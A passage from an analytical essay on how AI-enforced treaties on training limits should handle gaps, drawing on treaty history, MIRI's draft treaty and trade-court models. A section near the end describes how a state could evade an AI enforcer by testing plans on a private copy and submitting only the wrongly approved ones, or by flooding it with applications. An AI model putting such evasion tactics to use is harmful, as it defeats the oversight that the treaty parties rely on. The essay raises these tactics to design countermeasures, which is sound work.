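If states reliably spoke up against defaults they disliked, the two groups should look more alike. Some of the difference could reflect the kinds of treaty that contain each clause, although Hyvarinen thinks framing has an effect even after accounting for this. A more serious limitation is that most states never expect to appear before the court, so they have little to lose by leaving the clause alone. A default that would cut off a country's supply of chips should get more attention from its ministry.

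The history of investment treaties makes that less certain, because the stakes there were high. According to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, even officials in Western states may have underestimated these treaties before arbitrators "filled in the blanks". A penalty default might lead a government to address the issue explicitly in its next treaty, but two states may sign only one treaty on training limits. However, van Aaken cites research showing that experienced negotiators anticipate other people's moves better than most people do. The delegations to an AI treaty would probably include some experienced negotiators, along with engineers who could test the enforcer before the states sign.

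Even a well-prepared state may choose to stay silent. To get data generation excluded, B might have to explain why it matters, which could reveal how B trains its models. A company can weigh the sales it would lose by disclosing this against the penalty for silence, but a government may consider the information a military secret and accept the penalty, or refuse to sign.

### Finding the defendant

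A lease has two parties, so whoever isn't suing is the defendant. Suppose instead that A promises 20% of the time on its cluster to B and a third state, C, together, and the three leave the division open. B asks the enforcer for its part. A owes the time but doesn't care how the other two divide it, so C is the state with something to lose. If the enforcer treats C as the defendant, B receives only what C was willing to leave it, and the reverse would hold if C had applied first. The division then depends on who applies first, and B and C each do better by waiting for the other to apply.

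Holding each accused state to its own proposal could also give parties to the same treaty different limits. Suppose C had proposed during the training negotiations that each operation spent on data should count as half an operation. A would then have to count data operations in full, C would count them as half, and B would not count them at all. The enforcer can avoid this by giving every accused state the most lenient reasonable reading, whatever that state proposed, but for limits this makes the rule the same as the permissive default.

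There may also be no claimant, as when an agent checks B's orders before carrying them out. Treating the state that the enforcer would restrict as the defendant solves this for the training limit but not for the cluster, where the enforcer could be holding A to its promise of computing time or B to its promise of inspections. The share is 5% in one case and 15% in the other, so a system that monitored both promises would have no single figure to apply.

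### Matching the default to the reason for silence

Ben-Shahar argues that the right default depends on why the text is silent, so his rule would apply alongside the others. If the parties wanted to save the cost of drafting, the court should supply the usual term. If one party caused the gap and could have closed it easily, the court should rule against that party. If they tried to agree and failed, each should be able to enforce the contract, but only on the other's terms. American courts already give some weight to the reason for a gap. They will supply payment terms when a contract is silent about them, but may refuse to enforce a contract that says payment terms are "to be agreed".

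Any of the three default rules could therefore apply to the same treaty between A and B, depending on what the delegations had considered. If neither delegation had thought of data generation, the enforcer should look for the rule most states would choose, provided there is enough evidence of one. If only B's delegation had thought of it, and had kept quiet because B was planning a huge run, the enforcer should count the data. In fact, both delegations argued about it and gave up, so the enforcer should let A enforce the limit only as B understood it.

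Some silences fit none of these rules. The political scientist Koremenos (2012) argues that states leave out important provisions by design, and points out that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty has no provisions on punishment while the coffee agreements of the 1960s set them out in great detail. An enforcer that treated the missing punishments as an oversight might borrow some from other treaties, adding what the parties had chosen to omit. Ben-Shahar limits his rule to parties who have agreed on a substantial part of the deal. If A had promised only to "assist B with computing", there would be too little to enforce, and the enforcer should decline to decide.

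Matching the default to the reason for the silence is sensible, but A and B will then dispute what that reason was. B will describe the silence as a known disagreement, and A will say that its delegation never understood what B was planning. A judge could hear the negotiators as witnesses, but an AI enforcer may have only the negotiating record, which each delegation wrote partly with later disputes in mind.

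## Writing the default into the treaty

A and B can avoid a dispute over why their treaty is silent by including a residual clause, which states what the enforcer must do when it finds a silence. The main argument for such a clause is that both parties consent to the default. If B's delegation signed it, B can't complain that the enforcer or its developers invented it. A residual clause can also remove gaps by making the treaty, in Kolb's sense, either open, so that silence always permits, or closed, so that silence always prohibits. In his article for the Lieber Institute, Kolb adds that most of the law protecting people in wartime is neither, so lawyers still have gaps to fill. A treaty on AI could end up just as unclear unless its parties choose one or the other.

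### Clauses in existing treaties

One of the oldest residual clauses, the Martens clause, dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899, where governments could not agree on whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. The Russian delegate Fyodor Martens proposed a declaration that, in cases the new rules did not cover, civilians and soldiers would keep the protection of principles drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and "the requirements of the public conscience". The clause stops a commander from arguing that a method of war must be lawful just because no rule mentions it. In Kolb's account, the commander may still use the method, but only if it also passes a test of humanity. The clause was easy to sign because it is vague, which also makes it hard to automate. Few people have any view on whether B's mathematical problems should count towards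 a limit, so an enforcer that consulted the public conscience would have to make up the answer.

Under the preamble to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, by contrast, the rules and principles of general international law continue to govern "matters not regulated by this Convention". This works well where the general law has a rule. For example, the convention has no express provision on how much force a coast guard may use to arrest a ship. In 1999 the law of the sea tribunal took the answer from general international law, relying on a separate article that allows it to do so. The clause would achieve very little for A and B, because general international law has no rule on generating training data. The enforcer would again face the Lotus principle and the arguments about it.

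Article 7(2) of the 1980 UN sales convention, which covers sales between businesses in different countries, sets a two-step default for questions that fall within the convention's subject but that its text does not expressly settle. The judge first looks for an answer in the general principles on which the convention is based. If there is no such principle, the judge uses the ordinary rules for deciding which country's law applies, and follows that law.

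For example, the convention entitles a seller to interest on a late payment but sets no rate, because the delegates could not agree on one. Some arbitrators have derived a rate from the principle of full compensation, while most courts have gone to the second step and used a national rate. The rates vary, but every seller gets interest. A and B could copy this structure if they named a fallback text that does have an answer, but both would check that answer before agreeing to the text.

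The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes prohibition the default. It treats every toxic chemical as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the exception applies only if the types and quantities fit such a purpose. The permitted purposes include industry, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A state therefore cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal in Salisbury in 2018 belonged to a family that was not yet on the convention's lists, but using it as a weapon was already illegal.

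This clause shifted the uncertainty from which chemicals were banned to which purposes were allowed. In 2002, Russian forces ended a siege in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an anaesthetic, which killed more than 120 hostages. States argued for years about whether this kind of use counted as law enforcement, until a majority decided in 2021 that it did not. A similar clause on computing would cover methods that nobody has thought of yet, a large advantage in AI. But the enforcer would have to judge what B intended, and computing logs are better evidence of types and quantities than of intentions.

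Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty sets aside the disagreement over territorial claims. When twelve states signed the treaty in 1959, seven of them claimed parts of the continent, three of those claims overlapped, and other signatories recognised none of them. Under the article, no state gives up its claim or its objection to a claim. No state may make a new claim while the treaty is in force, and nothing anyone does there in the meantime can strengthen or weaken an existing one. Scientists can therefore build a station without giving their government a legal argument for a claim.

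A and B could likewise agree that neither generating data nor tolerating it is evidence of what the limit means. That would protect A from the argument that it had accepted B's reading by failing to object. But B would still have its model. The Antarctic clause has worked partly because the signatories could do their research without settling who owned the ground, whereas B's advantage comes from the activity itself.

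### "Other physical principles"

A residual clause can also have a gap. The clearest example is in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. These defences then consisted of interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. Article III allowed each side to deploy them only at two fixed sites on land. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers.

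The negotiators knew that someone might one day shoot down missiles with lasers or another new technology. They covered this in Agreed Statement D, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972). If either side created systems "based on other physical principles", the two governments would discuss how to limit them and would have to agree on the limits under the treaty's amendment procedure. The statement's declared purpose was to ensure that the parties kept their obligation not to deploy systems except as Article III allowed.

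In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on missile defences, including weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" the development and testing of systems based on new physical concepts, and ruled out only their deployment. Until then, the administration had told Congress and US allies that Article V also covered such systems.

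The next day, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser who had helped negotiate the treaty, set out both readings in a memo to McFarlane, *ABM Treaty Interpretation*. Both governments accepted that "created" could include research, development and testing. On the traditional reading, Article V still limited how a state could create a new system, so the state could develop and test one only if it was fixed and land-based. On the broad reading, Statement D was a separate rule for new technology that restricted only deployment. Nitze considered the legal question ambiguous. The negotiating record showed that the Americans had wanted strict controls on futuristic systems and that the Soviets had resisted but reluctantly accepted a limit on deployment.

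The CIA's *ABM Treaty Interpretation* (1987) sets out a reasonable textual argument for the broad reading. If the treaty's definition of an ABM system already covered future technology, the ordinary articles would have applied to it and Statement D would have been superfluous. But the statement's opening words refer to an existing obligation not to deploy, which makes sense only if the treaty already covered the new systems. On this traditional reading, Statement D was still useful because it told the parties how to agree on exceptions. The traditional reading seems better, though not by enough to make the broad one absurd.

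The origin of the new reading also counts against it, because officials found the permission when they were looking for one. McFarlane (1985), in *Meeting with the National Security Planning Group*, told Reagan that they had discovered it while exploring the treaty for the boundaries of SDI research. The Soviet government went to the opposite extreme. According to an American official's summary in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, it held that the treaty prohibited every system it did not expressly permit, and that Statement D could not authorise anything new. The two governments had signed the same default, but the United States now treated it as the rule of an open system and the Soviet Union as the rule of a closed one.

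Reagan's decision of 11 October, in the White House's *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), called the broader reading "fully justified" but kept the programme within the narrower one. Nitze had noted that the narrower reading allowed the planned five-year, $26 billion programme. He had also warned that the American accusation that the Soviets were building an illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk depended on reading another agreed statement in light of the whole treaty. If the Americans read Statement D in isolation, the Soviets could do the same with the statement on radars. In July 1993 the Clinton administration declared the narrower reading correct, as Malamud reported in *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (1993). The official American position had changed twice in eight years without any change to the text, and the United States left the treaty in 2002.

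Statement D settled what would happen to deployment while the parties talked. It did not spell out what each side could do before deployment, which was where the money went in the 1980s. An AI enforcer could not have left this open, because it would have had to approve or refuse the first test in space. A residual clause for an AI enforcer therefore has to cover each stage of the work separately and state what happens if the talks fail.

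### Instructions for an AI enforcer

States may tell an interpreter how to read their treaty. Article 31(4) of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to give a term a special meaning if the parties intended one. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that states can also write special rules of interpretation, because they may set aside the Vienna rules, as they may all but a few norms of international law. A treaty could rank its obligations in case they conflict, or direct AI agents to follow the settled practice of other agents under the same treaty. The parties could also add such rules in a later agreement.

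Article 31(4) helps more with ambiguous words than with gaps. It would let A and B give "training run" a special meaning that includes or excludes data generation, but they failed to settle which. A rule about silence doesn't define a term, so Article 31(4) doesn't apply to it. The rule binds the enforcer because it is a treaty provision like any other, and A and B should write it as a separate article.

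Examples would make such an article more precise. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a tribunal could rule in advance on hypothetical cases, and the agents would then follow those rulings. The American delegation to the ABM negotiations did something similar when it listed events that it would consider a test "in an ABM mode", such as a radar tracking a target on the path of a strategic missile. The list was a unilateral statement, so it showed only what one side thought. A and B would need to sign the examples jointly, and the enforcer's developers could then use them as tests.

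Parties can also choose which AI model will resolve disputes about gaps. Arbel and Hoffman found in experiments that language models often recover missing contract terms, and they propose "choice of model" clauses. The simplest version refers a dispute about an omitted or ambiguous term to a specified version of a named model, under an agreed procedure for asking the question. They compare this to contracts that specify which dictionary to use for disputed words.

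Companies replace their models every few months, so a clause has to deal with new versions. Arbel and Hoffman think that a clause with no version number should pick up later versions, as a reference to an industry standard usually does. This is sensible for a contract but risky for a treaty, because an update by a company in A could suddenly change B's obligations, even if nobody intended it. A and B would do better to freeze the version, keep sealed copies in both countries, and require both to approve a replacement. Neither state can then alter the model alone, though it will become outdated and people will have longer to find its weaknesses.

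Several models could vote instead. Arbel and Hoffman warn that current models tend to make the same errors, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than it looks. A panel also needs a rule for ties. When Arbel and Hoffman required a strict majority, their panel gave no answer for 8 of 119 contracts. In a treaty, the tie rule would be another default, and it might decide the most contentious questions.

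Naming a model does not set a default either, because the answer depends on the question. A could ask whether both states would have counted the data and learn that they probably would have, while B could ask the same model whether any article prohibits generating the data and learn that none does. The clause therefore has to specify the question as well as the model.

### What MIRI's draft treaty does

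The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI, has written a model treaty for such a halt. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the limit in the treaty between A and B. It mostly handles unforeseen cases by letting an international agency change the rules.

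If waiting would pose a security risk, the agency's director-general can immediately change the computing thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless a fifteen-member executive council approves it. The council tries for 24 hours to reach consensus and, if it fails, decides by majority. A state concerned about an "ambiguous situation" can ask another state to explain itself. The other state must respond within five days, and the council can adjudicate if that does not resolve the matter.

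The draft also contains two narrower defaults, one permissive and one restrictive. States must report training runs of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations in advance, and a run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within thirty days. But if the agency can't verify what a group of chips is doing, the owner must switch them off. The difference makes sense because in the first case the agency has failed to act on information it has, whereas in the second it lacks the information. The agency can extend the thirty days as often as it likes, though, so a state can appeal against delay but has no firm deadline to rely on.

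The draft would give A and B a partial answer. It defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters, so using a finished model to generate data would not count, but the draft would restrict research into better ways of generating data. If the agency later wanted to count the data itself, the procedure would depend on how one described the change. A majority of the council can change a definition, but every party must accept a fundamental revision of an article's purpose, and B would certainly argue that this was one.

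The commentary on the draft acknowledges that world leaders may hesitate to give technical experts this much power. It suggests separate procedures for different definitions, depending on how much each matters and how quickly the technology is changing. A later version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes an executive council that begins with only the United States and China, partly because a smaller group can change an agreement faster. This is more realistic about power, but it makes deadlock harder to resolve. If the two rivals have one vote each, neither can outvote the other, so the treaty would still need a default for the enforcer to follow when they disagree.

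### Agreeing on a default without agreeing on the answer

The obvious objection is that A and B will fail to agree on the default for the same reason they could not agree on data generation. Each can work out what a proposed default would do to B's plan, so A will reject permission and B will reject prohibition.

This is largely right about questions the parties already know they disagree on. It is less true of questions nobody has thought of, because neither side can tell which answer it will want. In 1972 the Americans pressed for strict controls on future missile defences and the Soviets resisted them. Thirteen years later, the two sides had swapped positions. States that are equally unsure about their future interests have a reason to choose a default they could accept whichever side they end up on.

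A and B can therefore list their known disagreements in an annex, with a special rule for each, and adopt a general default for all other gaps. A special rule can be a compromise, such as one that counts data at a fraction of its operations, expires after two years, or imposes a limited standstill while talks continue. Negotiators who had failed to agree on the substance wrote several of the clauses above, including those on civilian fighters, interest rates and Antarctica.

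Those precedents are only partly reassuring, because vagueness helped states agree on at least the Martens clause. Parties to a treaty enforced by AI can test a clause before they sign, and will see which of them it favours. Arbel and Hoffman expect that some parties to a contract will run the chosen model, dislike its prediction about a silence, and sign anyway because raising the matter could prevent a deal. They note that lawyers disagree about whether this is real consent. It seems real enough for a state that has legal advisers and is free not to sign, particularly if the treaty states the default so that the state does not have to infer it from a model's behaviour.

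If A and B cannot agree even on a special rule, they can remove the question from the enforcer's powers and leave it to their governments. B can then go ahead unless A and B also agree that B must wait.

### Two clauses for A and B

An open clause for the treaty on training limits could read:

> Computing counts towards the limit only if this treaty expressly includes it. A party that intends to use more than 10^25 operations of uncounted computing to develop a model shall notify the other party 60 days before it starts. The enforcer shall record this computing as unregulated, and neither party may cite the record as evidence of what the limit means.

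A closed clause could read:

> Computing used mainly to develop a model counts towards the limit for that model, whether or not this treaty mentions it, unless the annex exempts it. A party may apply to three experts, appointed by the Secretary-General of the Permanent Court of Arbitration, for a further exemption. If they do not answer within 90 days, the exemption takes effect for the project in the application.

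Under the open clause, B notifies A and waits 60 days. It then uses 4 × 10^26 operations on data and 0.8 × 10^26 on training, and ends at 80% of the limit. The clause gives A two months to make B an offer, which the permissive default alone would not. It also includes a protection borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, so letting B proceed does not weaken A's legal position. If B tries to start early, the enforcer holds the job until the 60 days are over.

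Under the closed clause, the same plan comes to 4.8 × 10^26 operations, and the enforcer blocks it unless B has an exemption. An outsider appoints the experts because B could otherwise refuse to choose one, wait 90 days and receive its exemption. Three governments blocked their treaty commissions in much the same way in 1950.

The clauses also decide cases that A and B never discussed. The table assumes that the treaty's limit applies to single training runs and that the annex is empty.

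| What B does | Open clause | Closed clause |
|---|---|---|
| Generates data with 4 × 10^26 operations and trains on it with 0.8 × 10^26 | No breach if B gives notice | Breach, unless the experts exempt the data |
| Trains four models with 0.75 × 10^26 operations each and merges them into one | No breach, since each run is at 75% | Breach if B planned the merger, since the total is 3 × 10^26 |
| Answers customers' questions with 5 × 10^26 operations, then trains on the answers with 0.8 × 10^26 | No breach | Probably no breach, since the main purpose was to serve customers |

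The closed clause is weakest in the last case. B could offer a free service that attracts many questions about mathematics, and the enforcer would have to decide what the service was mainly for. A could add a test of quantities like the Chemical Weapons Convention's, so that a service far larger than its customers need would count as development. That would help, but somebody would still have to estimate that need.

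A and B can also bargain over the clause and the limit together. B might accept the closed clause if the limit rose to 5 × 10^26, because its whole plan would then fit. A might accept the open clause if the limit fell to 0.5 × 10^26, which would force B to use a smaller training run however much data it generated. Each offer has a drawback for the state making it. With the higher limit, for example, B could skip generating data and use all 5 × 10^26 operations for training, and A would have to decide whether that worried it more than B's original plan.

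## How accurate an enforcer must be before gap-filling pays

A residual clause can tell the AI enforcer to fill gaps or to leave them alone. Which is better depends partly on how often the enforcer would fill a gap wrongly. Economists have modeled this relationship for trade courts. In *The Role of Dispute Settlement Procedures in International Trade Agreements*, Maggi and Staiger (2011) observe that most WTO disputes seem to concern vague provisions or silences, although economic models usually treat disputes as being about enforcing clear duties. They then work out what kind of text governments should write and how far a court should go in completing it.

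### Why governments leave agreements incomplete

Staiger (2012), in *Trade Agreements, Incomplete Contracts and Offshoring*, points out that the WTO agreement fills 24,000 pages and still falls far short of a complete contract. A model he developed with Henrik Horn and Giovanni Maggi explains this by the cost of writing. Each policy that the text regulates adds a cost *c*ₚ, and each circumstance that it takes into account, such as a surge in imports, adds a cost *c*ₛ. If the text covers *n*ₚ policies and *n*ₛ circumstances, the total cost is

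*C* = *c*ₛ × *n*ₛ + *c*ₚ × *n*ₚ.

The best agreement is the one with the highest expected joint welfare after subtracting *C*. Governments can save money by writing a rule that ignores circumstances, or by leaving a policy out of the agreement.

In this model, governments should never regulate subsidies while leaving tariffs free, because the harm comes from each state setting tariffs in its own interest. They can leave subsidies out as long as a subsidy is a poor substitute for a tariff. Otherwise, a government that has promised low tariffs will use subsidies to get the same advantage. Leaving subsidies out also does more harm as the volume of trade grows. *Trade Agreements as Incomplete Contracts* (Maggi 2011) suggests this is one reason the WTO regulates domestic subsidies more than its predecessor did.

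For A and B, training is like the tariff and data generation is like the subsidy. If generated data could replace only a little training when they signed, leaving data generation out of the treaty did little harm at first, but the omission does more harm as the data improves. The comparison is limited because the model's governments choose the text together to maximise their joint welfare, whereas A and B left data generation out because they disagreed.

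### A court that sometimes gets it wrong

Maggi and Staiger's model of disputes has an importing government, which chooses between free trade and protection, and an exporting government, which can complain about the choice. Battigalli and Maggi (2002), in *International agreements on product standards*, had already modelled arbitration for situations that an agreement does not cover. The newer model adds a choice of text and a court that makes mistakes. Its symbols translate to A and B as follows, with B as the importer:

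| Symbol | Meaning in the trade model | Meaning for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| *s* | The circumstances, such as whether imports have surged | How much generated data adds to a model's capability |
| γ | The importer's gain from protection | B's gain from generating data |
| γ∗ | The exporter's loss from protection | A's loss if B generates data |
| Γ = γ − γ∗ | The joint gain from protection, which can be negative | The joint gain from data generation |
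| *c* and *c*∗ | What a dispute costs the importer and the exporter | What a dispute costs B and A |
| *q* | The court's general inaccuracy, from 0 to 1 | The enforcer's general inaccuracy |
| *k* | How hard the circumstances are to judge, from 0 to ½ | The same |

The governments can write three kinds of text. A silent text lets the importer protect its industry, and a rigid text always requires free trade. A vague text allows protection under a condition such as "substantial injury to the domestic industry". This condition is clearly true in some extreme cases, clearly false in others and undefined in between.

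They can also let the court fill gaps in a silent text, grant exceptions to a rigid one or interpret a vague one, or they can limit it to enforcing duties that are already clear. According to Goldstein and Steinberg (2008), the WTO's Appellate Body made law by filling gaps and clarifying ambiguity.

The events then happen in order:

1. The governments choose the text and the court's mandate.
2. The circumstances *s* arise, and both governments see them.
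3. The importer chooses free trade or protection.
4. The exporter decides whether to complain.
5. If it complains, both governments pay their dispute costs, the court rules, and the ruling takes effect automatically.

The court tries to choose the policy with the higher joint payoff, which is the one the governments would have chosen if they had written a rule for the case. It sees the circumstances but gets only a noisy signal of Γ. The chance that it picks the wrong policy is *q* × *k*, so even the least accurate court does no worse than a coin toss.

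### Three ranges of accuracy

The main result has two cut-offs for the court's inaccuracy, *q*₁ and *q*₂. Below *q*₁, the governments should leave the text silent and let the court fill the gaps. Between the cut-offs, they should write a vague text and let the court interpret it. Above *q*₂, they should write a vague or a rigid text and have the court enforce only its clear parts. The cut-offs depend on the payoffs and the dispute costs, so no single percentage applies to every enforcer.

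A good gap-filling court can produce the best possible outcome even if the text is very incomplete, disputes cost money and the court sometimes errs. Maggi explains that governments expect a correct ruling and behave accordingly, so nobody has to bring a case. In the middle range of accuracy, vague wording settles the extreme cases, so the court can err only on the rest. For instance, A and B could agree that data generation counts if it "substantially replaces training". A developer that spent a thousandth of its computing on generating data would clearly be outside the clause, and one that spent nearly all of it that way would probably be inside. The enforcer would judge the cases in between.

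If the enforcer is too inaccurate for gap-filling to be worthwhile, A and B should not let it decide unclear cases. Under the vague text, B may then do as it likes in those cases, which is the permissive default, while under a rigid text B must not generate data even when A would barely mind.

### When breaking the bargain is worth a try

Suppose that free trade would be jointly best but the importer considers protection anyway. The exporter will complain, because the model assumes that dispute costs are small compared with the stakes. The importer pays *c* for certain and keeps its gain γ only if the court errs. It therefore tries protection if

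chance of a wrong ruling > *c*/γ.

With a dispute cost of 1 and a gain of 10, the threshold error rate is 10%. If the court errs 5% of the time, an attempt to restrict trade brings in 0.5 on average and costs 1, so the importer leaves trade free. If the court errs 20% of the time, the attempt brings in 2 on average, so the importer makes it.

Conversely, the exporter may be tempted to complain even when protection is jointly best, hoping that the court will wrongly impose free trade. Complaining is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong ruling exceeds *c*∗/γ∗.

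For a rough idea of what is at stake for A and B, suppose that B always gains 10 from generating data. A loses 16 if the data adds a lot to capability and 4 if it adds little, and the two situations are equally likely. A dispute costs each state 1. Ideally B would generate data only when it adds little, for an average joint gain of 3. A flat ban produces 0, and so does unlimited permission, since the two states together gain 6 half the time and lose 6 the other half. A gap-filling enforcer does better than either if it is accurate enough:

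| Enforcer's error rate | What the states do | Average joint gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | B generates data only when it adds little, and A never complains | 3 |
| 15% | B also tries when the data adds a lot, and A complains about that | 1.55 |
| 30% | B always generates data, and A always complains | −0.8 |

The gain falls unevenly as errors increase. In this example, cutting the error rate from 11% to 9% raises the average gain from 1.67 to 3. Cutting it further to 1% adds nothing, because B is already behaving well at 9%. When the error rate is above 25%, A also starts to bring unfounded complaints, and the two states would do better with a flat rule in either direction.

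### When disputes cost almost nothing

AI therefore hurts A and B by making disputes cheaper. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, argues that generative AI cuts the cost of both drafting and litigation. Cheaper drafting lets parties close more gaps in advance, but cheaper litigation gives them less reason to. He expects contracts to become more complete where every gap is expensive, as in large infrastructure projects. A treaty on AI is probably more like those projects than like his main example, the sale of a used van, but A and B can't close a gap by drafting if they disagree about what to write.

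Suppose B's agents can argue a case at a cost of 0.01 instead of 1. The threshold error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. An enforcer that errs once in 200 cases would easily deter B at a cost of 1, but at 0.01 each attempt brings in 0.05 on average, five times what it costs.

B can also try repeatedly. If it submits 200 different plans and the enforcer's errors are independent, B has a 63% chance of at least one wrongful approval, for a total cost of 2. Real errors would not be independent, since a model that rejects one plan will probably reject a close copy of it. This correlation lowers B's chances only until its agents start varying the plans more widely. A could also flood the enforcer with complaints about legitimate projects.

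A and B can respond by charging the loser a fee, *F*. If the enforcer errs with probability *e*, B gains from a bad attempt only if

*e* × γ − *c* > (1 − *e*) × *F*.

With a gain of 10, a dispute cost of 0.01 and an error rate of 0.5%, a fee of about 0.04 is enough to deter B. Even at an error rate of 5%, a fee slightly above 0.5 is enough. Honest parties would pay the fee only when the enforcer wrongly rules against them, so this remedy seems cheap. But the fee has to grow with B's gain, and B has an incentive to understate how much it would gain from a better model.

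Precedent makes wrong rulings more valuable. If a ruling also governs later cases with the same circumstances, B's threshold becomes

*c* / ((1 + δ × *p*) × γ),

where δ is the weight B gives to the future and *p* is the chance that the circumstances recur. With the original cost of 1 and gain of 10, a value of 9 for δ × *p* lowers the threshold from 10% to 1%. Treaty-following agents that look up each other's reasoning would create precedents of this kind, and the same question might come up thousands of times a year. Precedent does save the cost of arguing a settled point again. Maggi finds that it is more likely to help when rulings are inaccurate and governments care little about the future. A and B would care a lot, so they could let each ruling govern only its own case until a human body confirms it.

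### Judging the enforcer by its record

A and B can't use the number of disputes to judge whether their enforcer is accurate enough. No disputes arise if the enforcer is excellent at filling gaps, because neither party expects to get away with exploiting one, but none arise if it never fills gaps either, because complaining about a gap is pointless.

Each side's win rate can also mislead. Staiger reports that complainants won 82% of cases under the WTO's predecessor and 88% under the WTO. These rates don't establish a bias towards free trade, because an unbiased court could produce them. If complaining is expensive compared with defending, most disputes begin with an importer trying to get away with protection, and complainants usually win because they are usually right. Under the same conditions, governments' actual policies lean towards protection.

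Courts may also improve with practice. Pairs of WTO members bring fewer disputes against each other the longer both have belonged, which Maggi and Staiger (*Learning by Ruling and Trade Disputes*, 2017) explain as the court learning from its own rulings. They find evidence consistent with learning within a single area of trade law, but only weak signs that it carries over to other areas. This evidence is suggestive at best, because they can't observe the court's quality directly. Still, A and B should measure errors separately for each kind of gap, since an enforcer that handles chip exports well may handle data generation badly.

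Measuring an enforcer's errors requires knowing the right answers. Arbel and Hoffman have tested how well language models fill gaps in contracts, but some silences are what they call "true gaps", where there was no agreement to recover. In Maggi and Staiger's model, the right answer even for these gaps is the policy with the higher joint payoff. A and B never agreed to that standard, so an enforcer could be 99% accurate by it and still impose obligations that B had refused.

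### Where the model may not fit

In the model, the court's signal is unbiased, but an AI enforcer could have learned mostly from sources that share one side's view. A low average error rate is then less reassuring. Suppose the enforcer errs in 6% of cases and the two situations are equally common. If the errors are evenly spread, the error rate stays below B's threshold of 10% and B refrains when it should. If they all favour B, the enforcer errs in 12% of the cases where B should refrain, which is above the threshold, so B stops refraining.

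Predictable errors are probably a greater danger. In the model, the importer knows how often the court errs but not whether it will err in a given case. B could run a private copy of the enforcer on thousands of plans and submit only those that the copy wrongly approves. The error rate on the plans B submits would then approach 100%, even if the rate over all plans were 1%.

Keeping the enforcer's reasoning secret would make this harder, but it would also leave the parties less certain how the enforcer will rule. Schwartz and Sepe (2024) argue that uncertainty about how a court interprets contracts can stop parties from making good deals or completing them, and they propose letting parties obtain an interpretation partway through a contract. A and B could adapt this proposal by having a neutral party hold the enforcer and letting B learn its answer only through a formal application that A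 can see. B would get a ruling before it used 4 × 10^26 operations on data, and A would notice if B applied 200 times.

In the model, rulings also take effect automatically. This is nearly true of an enforcer that controls access to B's machines, but not of one that only recommends penalties. If B obeys only 60% of the rulings against it, an enforcer with a 5% error rate stops it 57% of the time. B then gets away with generating data in the other 43% of cases, which gains it 4.3 on average for a dispute cost of 1. Even an enforcer that made no errors would stop B only 60% of the time.

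The court must know the governments well enough to estimate Γ. A trade court can look at prices and factory closures. The AI enforcer would have to compare B's military and commercial gain with A's loss of security, using figures that both states keep secret and have reason to exaggerate. The gain and the loss can be added in the model because both are measured in the same unit, but A and B may not accept that unit.

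Finally, both governments in the model see the circumstances, and neither has private information when they sign. Maggi reports that it is never optimal to let the court override a clear term, but *Should Courts Always Enforce What Contracting Parties Write?* (Anderlini, Felli and Postlewaite, 2006) finds that it can be if one party has private information at signing.

In their example, a homeowner hires a contractor to replace a roof beam. Fixing the damp basement of a neglected house costs 100 but is worth only 76 to its owner. The contractor can't tell which houses are neglected, so he offers every owner the same price for the basement and sometimes takes on the wasteful job. If the court refuses to enforce beam contracts without a building permit, which costs 4, only the owners of neglected houses will pay for one, because they badly need the beam. The contractor can then identify these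 owners and avoid their basements, which raises the average joint gain from 31 to 40.

B had private information too, since it knew more than A about its plans for generated data. But the benefit of voiding terms depends on the court knowing which ones to void, and Anderlini and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clear guide for real courts. A and B would be wise not to let the enforcer override clear terms.

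### When one mistake is worse than the other

An AI enforcer often has to act before anyone can establish whether data generation defeats the bargain. An illustrative rule for that decision is to compare the harm from each possible mistake. Let *p* be the probability that the conduct defeats the bargain, *L*₁ the loss from wrongly permitting it, and *L*₂ the loss from wrongly blocking it. Permitting has an expected loss of *p* × *L*₁, and blocking has one of (1 − *p*) × *L*₂. Blocking is better if

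*p* > *L*₂ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

American judges make much the same comparison when they decide whether to issue an order before trial. Posner (1986) expressed it as a formula in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, where a supplier had cut off a distributor of surgical staplers. A judge should grant the order only if the irreparable harm to the plaintiff from refusing it, times the probability that the plaintiff will win, exceeds the irreparable harm to the defendant from granting it, times the probability that the plaintiff will lose. Posner found the distributor's harm irreparable mainly because the supplier was insolvent and could not have paid damages later. A has a similar problem, since nobody can force B to pay.

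Suppose the enforcer puts *p* at 40%. B first wants to generate the data and keep it in sealed files. If this defeats the bargain, B can delete the files, so *L*₁ is 1, while *L*₂, B's loss from idle machines, is 4. The threshold is 4/5, or 80%, so the enforcer lets B proceed. B then wants to train on the data, which is much harder to undo. If *L*₁ is now 36 and *L*₂ is still 4, the threshold falls to 4/40, or 10%, so the enforcer blocks the training. Together, the two decisions produce the narrow standstill described earlier.

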